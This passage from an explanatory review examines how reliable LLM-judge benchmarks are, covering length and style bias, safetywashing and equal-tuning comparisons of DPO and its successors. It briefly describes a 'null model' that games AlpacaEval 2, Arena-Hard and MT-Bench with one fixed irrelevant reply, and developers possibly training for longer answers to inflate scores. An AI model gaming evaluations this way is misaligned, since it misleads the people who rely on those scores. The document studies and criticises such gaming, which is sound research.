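The arithmetic of splitting applies equally to two small evaluations, two replications or two method papers. Noise may even help the kinds of paper that reviewers dislike. Suppose reviewers accept 30% of small method papers and 20% of equally good re-tests. If equal numbers of each were submitted, a lottery for the same number of places would accept 25% of both. Resubmission also reduces the method papers' relative advantage. After three independent rounds, 66% of the method papers and 49% of the re-tests would have been accepted, so the ratio between their acceptance rates would fall from 1.5 to about 1.35. Cortes and Lawrence made a related point in defence of inconsistent reviewing, which can prevent committees from rejecting the same type of paper every time.

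Method papers would have a systematic advantage in review only if many reviewers shared a preference for them, and the consistency experiments were not designed to detect a shared preference. If both committees had rejected every replication, that would have counted as agreement.

Noise in reviewing could still favour method papers indirectly if they take less work than other small papers, since an author could then submit more papers and have more chances of acceptance. This is plausible where a benchmark and baseline code already exist. To test it, researchers would need the acceptance rates and hours of work for small papers of different types that outside judges had rated equally good. NeurIPS's new contribution types could provide acceptance rates but not hours, and authors choose the type themselves.

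A rule change that affects only some researchers would give better evidence about how they choose projects. For 2027, ICLR limited authors to one paper with no qualified reviewer among its authors. A group under that limit gains less from writing papers that take little work, and has more reason to give its single submission the best chance. If such groups write incremental method papers because those papers take little work, the share of them among the groups' submissions should fall compared with groups the limit did not affect. The comparison would also have to include other conferences, because authors could send their remaining papers elsewhere.

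## What do benchmark gains by alignment methods show?

A student who changes one term in a preference-training method can measure the result with existing benchmarks. Three from 2023 and 2024 score a model's open-ended answers for $10 to $20, using a language model as the judge instead of a person. A higher score may mean that the new method works, but it can also come from the judge's biases or from chance.

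### How AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench work

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The tested model and a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every prompt. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the reference model would score 50% against itself (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

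In the original version, a model could raise its win rate by writing more. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, and when they asked for as much detail as possible it won 64.3%. They therefore fitted a statistical model to the judge's verdicts:

probability of winning = logistic(*m* + *w* × tanh(*d*) + *i*)

Here *m* is the general difference in quality between the tested model and the reference model, and *i* adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, in standard deviations, and *w* is how much length affects verdicts on this model. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The logistic function turns the total into a probability.

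To get the corrected win rate, they set *d* to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all the prompts. Suppose that on a typical prompt *m* and *i* add up to −0.4 and the length term adds 0.4. The total is zero, so the model wins half the time, but without the length term it would win 40%. After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores for concise and detailed answers were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction is incomplete, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length its instructions asked for.

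Arena-Hard-Auto, usually called Arena-Hard, has 500 harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt for qualities such as specificity and complexity, then sampled from the topics that scored well. A judge model writes its own answer to each prompt, then rates the tested model's answer against one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because model judges tend to favour the first answer.

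MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of the three. It comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) and has ten questions, each with a follow-up, in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and roleplay. In the usual version, the judge marks each answer out of ten without comparing it to a reference model's answer.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
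|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80, each with a follow-up |
| Reference model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023) | None |
| Score | Win rate, corrected for length | Win rate | Average mark out of 10 |
| Cost per model | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Pairs of leading models it can separate | 83.2% | 87.4% | 22.6% |

The last row is from Li and colleagues, who counted two models as separate if their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. By that standard, MT-Bench did not separate most of the 20 leading models.

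### Why preference-training papers use them

Preference training aims to produce answers that people like, but older benchmarks barely measured this. Zheng and colleagues noted that knowledge tests could not effectively distinguish a chat assistant from its base model, although users strongly preferred the assistant. Human judges could tell the difference but were slow and expensive. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

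Model judges were therefore a reasonable choice for a university group with little money. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper about combining preference-training methods, describes AlpacaEval as "fast, cheap, replicable". Once the first papers had reported these scores, later authors also needed them to compare their methods with earlier ones. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) observed that many papers reported results only or mainly on such benchmarks, partly because researchers believed the scores predicted a wide range of good behaviour.

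The best evidence for that belief was agreement with Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between Chatbot Arena's ranking and the corrected AlpacaEval scores across 38 models of widely varying quality. The correlation was 0.92 among the 20 leading models that Li and colleagues used. Method papers often compare models that are even closer in quality, such as one model trained in two slightly different ways, and neither correlation shows how reliably the benchmark ranks such similar models.

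Research on training methods has since moved towards reasoning, where a program can check the answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) calls mathematics one of the most widely used testbeds for new algorithms. A common choice is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Other benchmarks test agents, which are models that act through software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares four that test safety, including AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. These newer benchmarks don't measure whether an ordinary answer is helpful, so they don't directly replace the older three.

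### Length and style

RLHF tends to make answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a small model, Llama-7B, using three preference datasets. On one, a set of questions that needed long answers, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper also sorted answers into narrow length bands and measured how much the reward model's score rose within each band. The rise within bands accounted for only 2% of the total gain on the long-answer questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers.

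They also replaced the reward model with a rule that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. Model judges compared the resulting answers with those of the original SFT model on 500 prompts per dataset. The model trained with the length rule won 56% on the long-answer questions, 59% on technical questions and 64% on dialogue, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for the model trained with standard RLHF.

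A preference for longer answers does not seem to explain the judges' choices. On the long-answer questions, the model trained on the length rule averaged only 118 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues kept the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, these averaged 141 tokens but won just 48%. Training towards a target length, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, apparently improved the answers in other ways too. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the reward model than on the judges, because the crude length rule did equally well. A paper that reported only the 58% would have credited the gain to what the reward model had learned from preferences.

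Style is harder to correct for than length because nobody can count it. Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge also rated answers for style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness. On average across four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.73 with safety. But a judge that gives all its ratings together may rate an answer's style highly because it prefers the answer for other reasons, so the correlation does not prove that style determined the verdicts.

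Their next experiment gives stronger evidence, because they altered the answers themselves. They changed one important fact in each of the highest-scoring model's answers, which reduced its score by 13%. Rewriting the same answers in a sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. Some difference is reasonable, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and a false statement only part of it. But the false statement would surely be worse than the sarcasm for a user who relied on it.

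Feuer and colleagues also tested three SFT models before and after DPO on Arena-Hard and 19 benchmarks with known correct answers. They grouped the 19 benchmarks into three areas.

| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
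| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose much more than scores on the other benchmarks, and world knowledge fell slightly each time. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. The Magpie model became clearly safer, so a large gain on Arena-Hard can accompany a real improvement elsewhere. But the Tulu model's Arena-Hard score almost tripled while its safety score rose by less than a point.

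Arena-Hard is a proxy metric, an easily measured stand-in for the quantity that matters. It is a fairly good proxy for users' preferences. Feuer and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena for eight leading models, but only 0.40 with HELM, a broad set of tests with known answers. Arena-Hard is therefore reasonable evidence that a method makes answers more appealing, but claims about honesty or safety need other evidence.

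An LLM judge can even give high scores to answers that have nothing to do with the prompt. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every prompt. It achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. This was a deliberate attack, and anyone who read two of the answers would have noticed. The result is a good reason to check high scores without using the judge, though it isn't evidence that ordinary method papers cheat.

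### Noise and unequal tuning

Chance would affect the scores even if the judge had no biases. Suppose a model's true win rate on AlpacaEval 2, meaning the rate it would reach over an endless supply of similar prompts, is 50%. With 805 prompts, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 805), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the measured win rate will be off by more than that about a third of the time. This formula assumes each verdict is a clear win or loss. The judge gives probabilities instead, which vary less, so 1.8 points is an upper limit on the standard error.

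Suppose a student tries ten equally good settings of a new method. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.76 points, the top-scoring setting will therefore seem about 2.7 points better than the average one (1.54 × 1.76) by chance alone.

The errors are correlated because every setting answers the same 805 prompts. If those prompts happen to suit the student's model, all ten scores will be too high, and this shared error cancels out when the student compares them. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of *r*, the best setting's advantage is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 2.7 points to 1.9.

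Picking the best of ten settings would not favour the new method if the student did the same for the baseline. The next table shows the average apparent gain when the methods are equally good but the student tunes them unequally.

| Settings tried for the new method | Settings tried for the baseline | Apparent gain, independent errors | Apparent gain, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
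| 10 | 3 | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These figures don't account for random variation between training runs. Two runs with identical settings can produce slightly different models if they start from different random seeds, which gives the student more chances to find a flattering result.

In practice, some settings really are better than others. Suppose the true win rates of the ten settings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the measured win rates also contain independent errors. On average, the setting that scores best will then seem 4.1 points better than the mean of the ten, but it will really be 2.3 points better. A re-test with fresh prompts would remove the other 1.8 points. The 2.3 points would remain, but they come from tuning, and the same effort might have improved the baseline just as much. To find out whether the new method itself helps, someone has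 to tune the baseline equally carefully, which is the aim of controlled comparisons of DPO variants.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

A higher score on a safety benchmark may also just reflect a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing* by collecting the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general capability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used its value as each model's capability score.

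Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their results on each safety benchmark, counting higher results as safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rank the models identically, and −1 means the order is reversed. They called any correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

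| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that a model judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
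| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

*Safetywashing* reports that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated closely with general capability. The title refers to the danger that developers will present general improvements as progress on safety. One example is a version of the bias benchmark BBQ in which the text gives enough information to answer the question. BBQ includes this version as a check on ordinary question answering, and scores on it had a 0.77 correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind had reported performance on it as a safety result.

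The high correlations are large enough to take seriously, but the moderate ones are less certain. If there were no real relationship, about one benchmark in 20 would still show a correlation beyond ±0.4 by chance in a sample of 26 models. Several of the models also come from the same families, so they provide less evidence than 26 unrelated models would. The WMDP result is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology.

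This matters more for companies' announcements of new models than for most method papers. The study compared different models, whereas a method paper usually trains the same model in two ways, which holds most of its capability constant. Ren and colleagues acknowledged this difference when discussing calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, but it can still help researchers compare two calibration techniques on a single model. Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would keep to such comparisons, because those working on corrupted images had drifted away from measures that controlled for capability.

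If the correlation is strong, the next, more capable model might achieve the gain reported in a method paper without using the method. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve.

Readers challenged that inference on the forum LessWrong, where the researchers summarised the study in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The commenter shash42 pointed out that newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety training, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. shash42 also noted that anyone could change a correlation by choosing different models. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations did not show a causal or permanent link and called them "a practical starting point". The commenter nostalgebraist said that a benchmark is only useful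 for safetywashing if scores on it rise substantially with capability. A correlation cannot show that, because it can be high even when all the models score almost the same.

Later studies support the general concern but complicate it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of bias, ethics and some other safety topics correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same topic. Some of these correlations, including those for privacy, were negative. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to expect negative correlations: people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can cause more harm.

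Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark was scored could matter more than its subject. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether two benchmarks both used a model judge strongly predicted how similarly they ranked models. Once they had accounted for that, a shared subject did not improve the prediction. When a new method wins on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, the results are therefore weaker evidence than three independent confirmations, because versions of GPT-4 have usually judged all three.

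Wang and colleagues showed that a small sample of models can be misleading. Among the first seven models they tested, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour by an agent seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks themselves, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction.

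They also found a flaw in the scoring of R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models. This is because 52.7% of the records are unsafe and the scoring rule gives no direct credit for recognising safe behaviour.

### Re-tests outside alignment

Long before anyone used model judges, machine learning researchers were finding that reported gains disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues point to several areas where simple, well-tuned baselines beat months of published progress. One of their examples is a 2020 study by Prabhu and colleagues on continual learning, where a model must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

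The study by Hochlehnert and colleagues covers reasoning models. The two AIME exams from 2024 contain only 30 problems in total, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. A small DeepSeek model scored 28.7% on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Another source of variation was hardware, with one model's score differing by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

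They then re-tested nine models that other groups had made by training this DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning. They used the same software for every model, chose the best sampling settings for each and averaged over ten runs. The original model scored 28.7% on the 2024 problems and 22.3% on the 2025 problems. The developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but its three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 problems, with no significant improvement. Two other models did better on the 2024 problems, but their lead shrank on the 2025 problems and was no longer significant. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly on both sets, scoring 37.0% on the 2024 problems and 30.3% on the 2025 problems.

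Two of the nine were developed to produce shorter answers, so not all nine had failed at their purpose. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains when applied to models with no earlier training in reasoning. SFT on worked solutions from stronger models improved results consistently, including on the 2025 problems. The re-test therefore separated methods that worked from methods that only seemed to. It used problems whose answers a program can check, which removes a judge's bias towards length and style but does not solve the problem of small samples.

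### The case for benchmarks

The Open-RS developers had made a precise claim about a public test, so Hochlehnert and colleagues could show that the gains did not hold up. Nobody could have contradicted the developers if they had published only a few impressive answers. The same openness let other people reproduce DeepScaleR's gain, which made it more credible. Most of the criticism of benchmarks in this field also depends on benchmarks. Feuer and colleagues needed 19 of them to show what Arena-Hard was missing.

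Benchmarks also let outsiders compete with well-known laboratories. Five self-described independent researchers wrote *Safety, or Just Capability?*, and they could find the flaw in R-Judge because its records and scoring code were public. Without shared tests, readers would have to rely more on reputation. Ren and colleagues, though skeptical of most safety benchmarks, complained that people already label work as safety research just because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

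A widely used benchmark can also improve. Dubois and colleagues developed the length correction for AlpacaEval after its public leaderboard showed how easily developers could raise their scores with longer answers. The correction moved several companies' models up the ranking, while the largest falls were among openly available models trained with RLHF. This fits the suspicion that some developers had been training their models to give longer answers, though it doesn't prove that they meant to.

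These advantages are greatest when a benchmark is public and cheap to run, because other people can then repeat the comparison. But a low cost also makes it easy for authors to try dozens of settings and report the best one. Raising the cost would discourage excessive tuning, but also re-tests. It would be better for authors to tune on a separate set of prompts, use the benchmark only for the final comparison, and report how many settings they tried for each method.

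## Did the successors of Direct Preference Optimization improve on it?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a good case for testing whether gains remain when methods are tuned equally well, because it has many named successors and several groups have since compared them side by side. In the most carefully tuned of these comparisons, the best successors did about as well as DPO and the rest did worse. In other comparisons a successor came out ahead, but not always the same one.

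### How DPO works

DPO and RLHF have the same goal, which is to find the model π that maximises this quantity:

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, π₀ is the reference model from which training starts, usually an SFT model, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. The drift is measured by KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) over the answers the new model writes, where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the new model gives to an answer. KL is zero if the two models are identical.

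Mathematicians know the form of the best solution:

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, its probability rises by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the other. *Z*(*x*) rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice.

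*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, gets round this problem by solving the equation for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β × log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) + β × log *Z*(*x*)

The next step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF also uses to train reward models. It gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ is the logistic function. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels in the subtraction. Let *R*(A) stand for the log ratio log(π(A|*x*) / π₀(A|*x*)), and suppose that A is the preferred answer. Training then minimises:

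DPO loss = −log σ(β × [*R*(A) − *R*(B)])

This loss needs no reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the loss still implicitly penalizes drift from the reference model, because it contains that model.

Suppose the reference model gives A a log-probability of −40 and the worse answer, B, −38, so it is more likely to write B. After some training, the figures are −38 for A and −41 for B. *R*(A) is then 2 and *R*(B) is −3, a difference of 5. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, when both log ratios were zero. The strength of the next update on this pair is proportional to 1 − σ(0.5), or 0.38, compared with 0.5 at the start. DPO therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. With β at 0.01, this factor would still be 0.49, and the model would drift further from the reference model before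 the updates faded.

### How parts of the loss became papers

Almost every symbol in the DPO loss has inspired a new method. The table shows four of these methods and uses two more quantities. *M* is the average log-probability per token in the answer. *O* is the log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* = exp(*M*) is the typical probability of a token in the answer.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Aim |
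|---|---|---|
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | (*R*(A) − *R*(B) − 1/(2β))² | Avoid overfitting to clear-cut preferences |
| SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) | −log σ(β × [*M*(A) − *M*(B)] − γ) | Match the reward to the way the model generates text |
| ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) | SFT loss − λ × log σ(*O*(A) − *O*(B)) | Combine SFT and preference training in one stage |
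| APO-Zero (Anchored Preference Optimization) | −σ(β × *R*(A)) + σ(β × *R*(B)) | Raise preferred answers and lower rejected ones separately |

IPO addresses a weakness in the Bradley–Terry model. If every labeller prefers A to B, the model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward, so DPO's loss keeps falling as B becomes less likely. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, worried that DPO could drift too far and end up with a model that always gives the same answer. IPO sets a finite target for the difference between the log ratios. With β at 0.1 the target is 5, which equals the difference in the example, so the IPO loss is zero and training on this pair stops. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar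 and colleagues also ran a small synthetic experiment in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO did not.

SimPO drops the reference model and uses an answer's average log-probability per token as the reward. It also adds a margin, γ, by which the preferred answer should lead. Suppose that A, the preferred answer, has 20 tokens and B has 25, and that the trained model gives A an average log-probability of −1.9 per token and B −1.64. B is still more likely per token, even though DPO ranks the pair correctly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that this mismatch is common under DPO. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the SimPO loss for the pair is 1.72, far above the 0.69 it would be if A led by exactly the margin. *SimPO* (2024), by Meng, Xia and Chen, concludes that the method "consistently outperforms existing approaches" and reports leads over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2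 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard.

ORPO also has no reference model. It adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so a developer can train in one stage instead of two. In the example, *p* is 0.150 for A and 0.194 for B, and the preference term is 0.86 before weighting by λ.

The first three methods all compare A with B, and that comparison can stay the same while both answers become less likely. If the log-probabilities of both fell by another 4, to −42 and −45, the difference between the log ratios would still be 5 and the DPO loss would still be 0.47, even though A, the preferred answer, would be less likely than under the reference model. APO-Zero, by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, has a separate term for each answer, so a model cannot fully make up for a less likely A by making B less likely too. Researchers call a loss like this pointwise, and call a loss pairwise if it depends only on the difference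 between the two answers.

All of these are direct alignment algorithms, which train on preference data with a loss function and no separate reward model. Nobody has a definitive count. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) lists 19 variants of DPO and dates them all to 2024, although Azar and colleagues posted IPO in 2023. Some variants change how the loss measures drift, some give certain pairs more weight, and others try to make training robust to wrong labels.

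### Comparison under equal tuning

The most careful comparison of DPO with its successors is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, first posted in February 2025 and accepted at ICML 2026. It covers seven successors: IPO, SimPO, ORPO, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT.

ORPO and ASFT were hard to compare with the others because they combine SFT and preference training in a single stage, which had been ORPO's main selling point. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the two, training a model with SFT first and then applying only the preference term. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. ASFT rose from 14.5% to 16.4%.

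The two methods also turned out to be close relatives. ASFT's preference term is an ordinary classification loss that treats A as a correct answer and B as an incorrect one:

ASFT term = −log *p*(A) − log(1 − *p*(B))

ORPO's preference term equals this plus one more:

ORPO term = ASFT term + log[*p*(A) × (1 − *p*(B)) + *p*(B) × (1 − *p*(A))]

In the example, the ASFT term is 2.12 and the extra term is −1.25, which add up to ORPO's 0.86, allowing for rounding. The expression in square brackets can't exceed 1, so the extra term is never positive and ASFT's loss is never lower than ORPO's. Adding the extra term also turns ASFT's loss, which scores each answer separately, into one that compares the answers.

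ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, so Gorbatovski and colleagues added one that multiplies the log odds. Tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.46 points and ASFT's by 8.27. All eight methods now had the same two stages and β as their main setting.

They then ran SFT on UltraChat (about 208,000 example conversations) and preference training on UltraFeedback (about 61,000 preference pairs). For each method they tried at least six values of β, usually with four learning rates. They dropped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO on the Llama models because it looked unpromising, and used only one rate for SimPO on the 8B model. They repeated the comparison on Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, on summarising Reddit posts, and on mathematics with two Qwen2.5 models. The experiments took 651 days of processor time in total.

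The table gives each method's percentage score at its best settings. The AlpacaEval 2 scores include the correction for length, and the mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Summaries, 3B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | None | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 35.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 91.2 | 32.8 |
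| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 91.4 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 91.6 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 90.2 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 92.6 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 91.8 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 91.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 30.8 |

Every method was much better than SFT alone, but no successor clearly beat DPO in any column. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, the standard errors are about 0.8 points, so ORPO's lead of 1.4 points over DPO could easily be due to chance. SimPO's lead of 2.5 points on Arena-Hard is more suggestive, but the 95% intervals extend almost 2 points either way and overlap. Both leads are much smaller than the largest one reported in the SimPO paper. In mathematics, no successor scored higher than DPO.

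Even these figures may overstate how well some methods perform, because Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the best settings using the same benchmark they report. When they averaged each method's three best settings as a check, ORPO, whose lead had come from a single good run, fell from first to last among the four pairwise methods on the 8B model. It averaged 25.7%, compared with 26.2% for DPO, 27.0% for SimPO and 27.1% for IPO.

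### Comparing answers in pairs or one at a time

The clearest difference in the table is between the pairwise and pointwise methods. On the 8B model, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on both benchmarks, by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and only one puts the top four in the pairwise group, so the probability of this result by chance is 1 in 70, or 0.014. On the 3B model, the gap on AlpacaEval 2 was only half a point, and on the summaries there was no clear gap.

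Because eight methods are a small sample and differ in more than one respect, Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested the reward formulas from two other variants, each with both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. With the 14B model, AlphaPO's formula scored 31.6% in mathematics with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise loss. The other formula, which uses a different measure of drift called forward KL, scored 28.4% and 27.5%. With the 7B model, the differences between the two losses were only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

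They concluded that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses matters more than how a method calculates the reward. That holds for the popular methods but not for forward KL, whose pairwise version scored 4.4 points below DPO. The averages for pairwise and pointwise methods in the table differ by only 1.5 points, so a poor reward formula can clearly do harm. The popular formulas may perform alike because researchers had already discarded the bad ones.

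Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. If the rewards of both answers to a prompt rise by the same amount, a pairwise loss stays the same, while a pointwise loss usually changes. Pointwise training pushes the model to correct the average reward for each prompt, even though that average doesn't affect which answer is better. The waste should matter most for mid-sized models, because small models can't learn the harder pairs anyway and large models have spare capacity.

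Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this idea with a tiny network on artificial data, averaging the results of 1,000 runs. When some prompts had higher average scores than others, the two kinds of loss did about equally well with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses did better with three, and the gap disappeared with more than four. This fits the language-model results, but they proposed the explanation after seeing those results, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

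A theorem in the same paper helps to explain why the other differences are so small. As β approaches zero, the losses of IPO, SimPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all push the model in the same direction as DPO's, apart from differences in how they adjust for length. In DPO, when β is tiny, σ is close to one half for every pair, so each pair gets about the same weight and training simply makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The variants differ largely in how they change those weights during training. DPO's best β on the 8B model was 0.003, far below the 0.1 in the worked example. This suggests that the theorem may apply here, but log ratios can grow large enough to offset a small β.

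### Other comparisons

Li compared DPO with its 19 variants on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, running each method five times. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the test was 1,319 further problems from the same set. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants scored higher, with ORPO highest at 53.9%, and eight scored lower. Because 19 comparisons offer many chances of a lucky result, Li required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. No variant was significantly better by that standard, and SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

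Li advises practitioners to use plain DPO, but the test was too weak to rule out useful gains. Scores typically varied by about two points between runs. With five runs per method and a strict threshold, a variant would have to be about seven points better than DPO for the test to detect it 80% of the time. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points may therefore be real. Li says the test could detect gains as small as one point, but the scores varied too much for that.

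Another part of the same study supports the opposite conclusion. Li found and fixed a bug that had made many runs with different random seeds identical, then retrained the main methods three times each. IPO then averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, a gap much larger than the variation between runs. With a 7B model, however, DPO beat IPO by 2.5 points.

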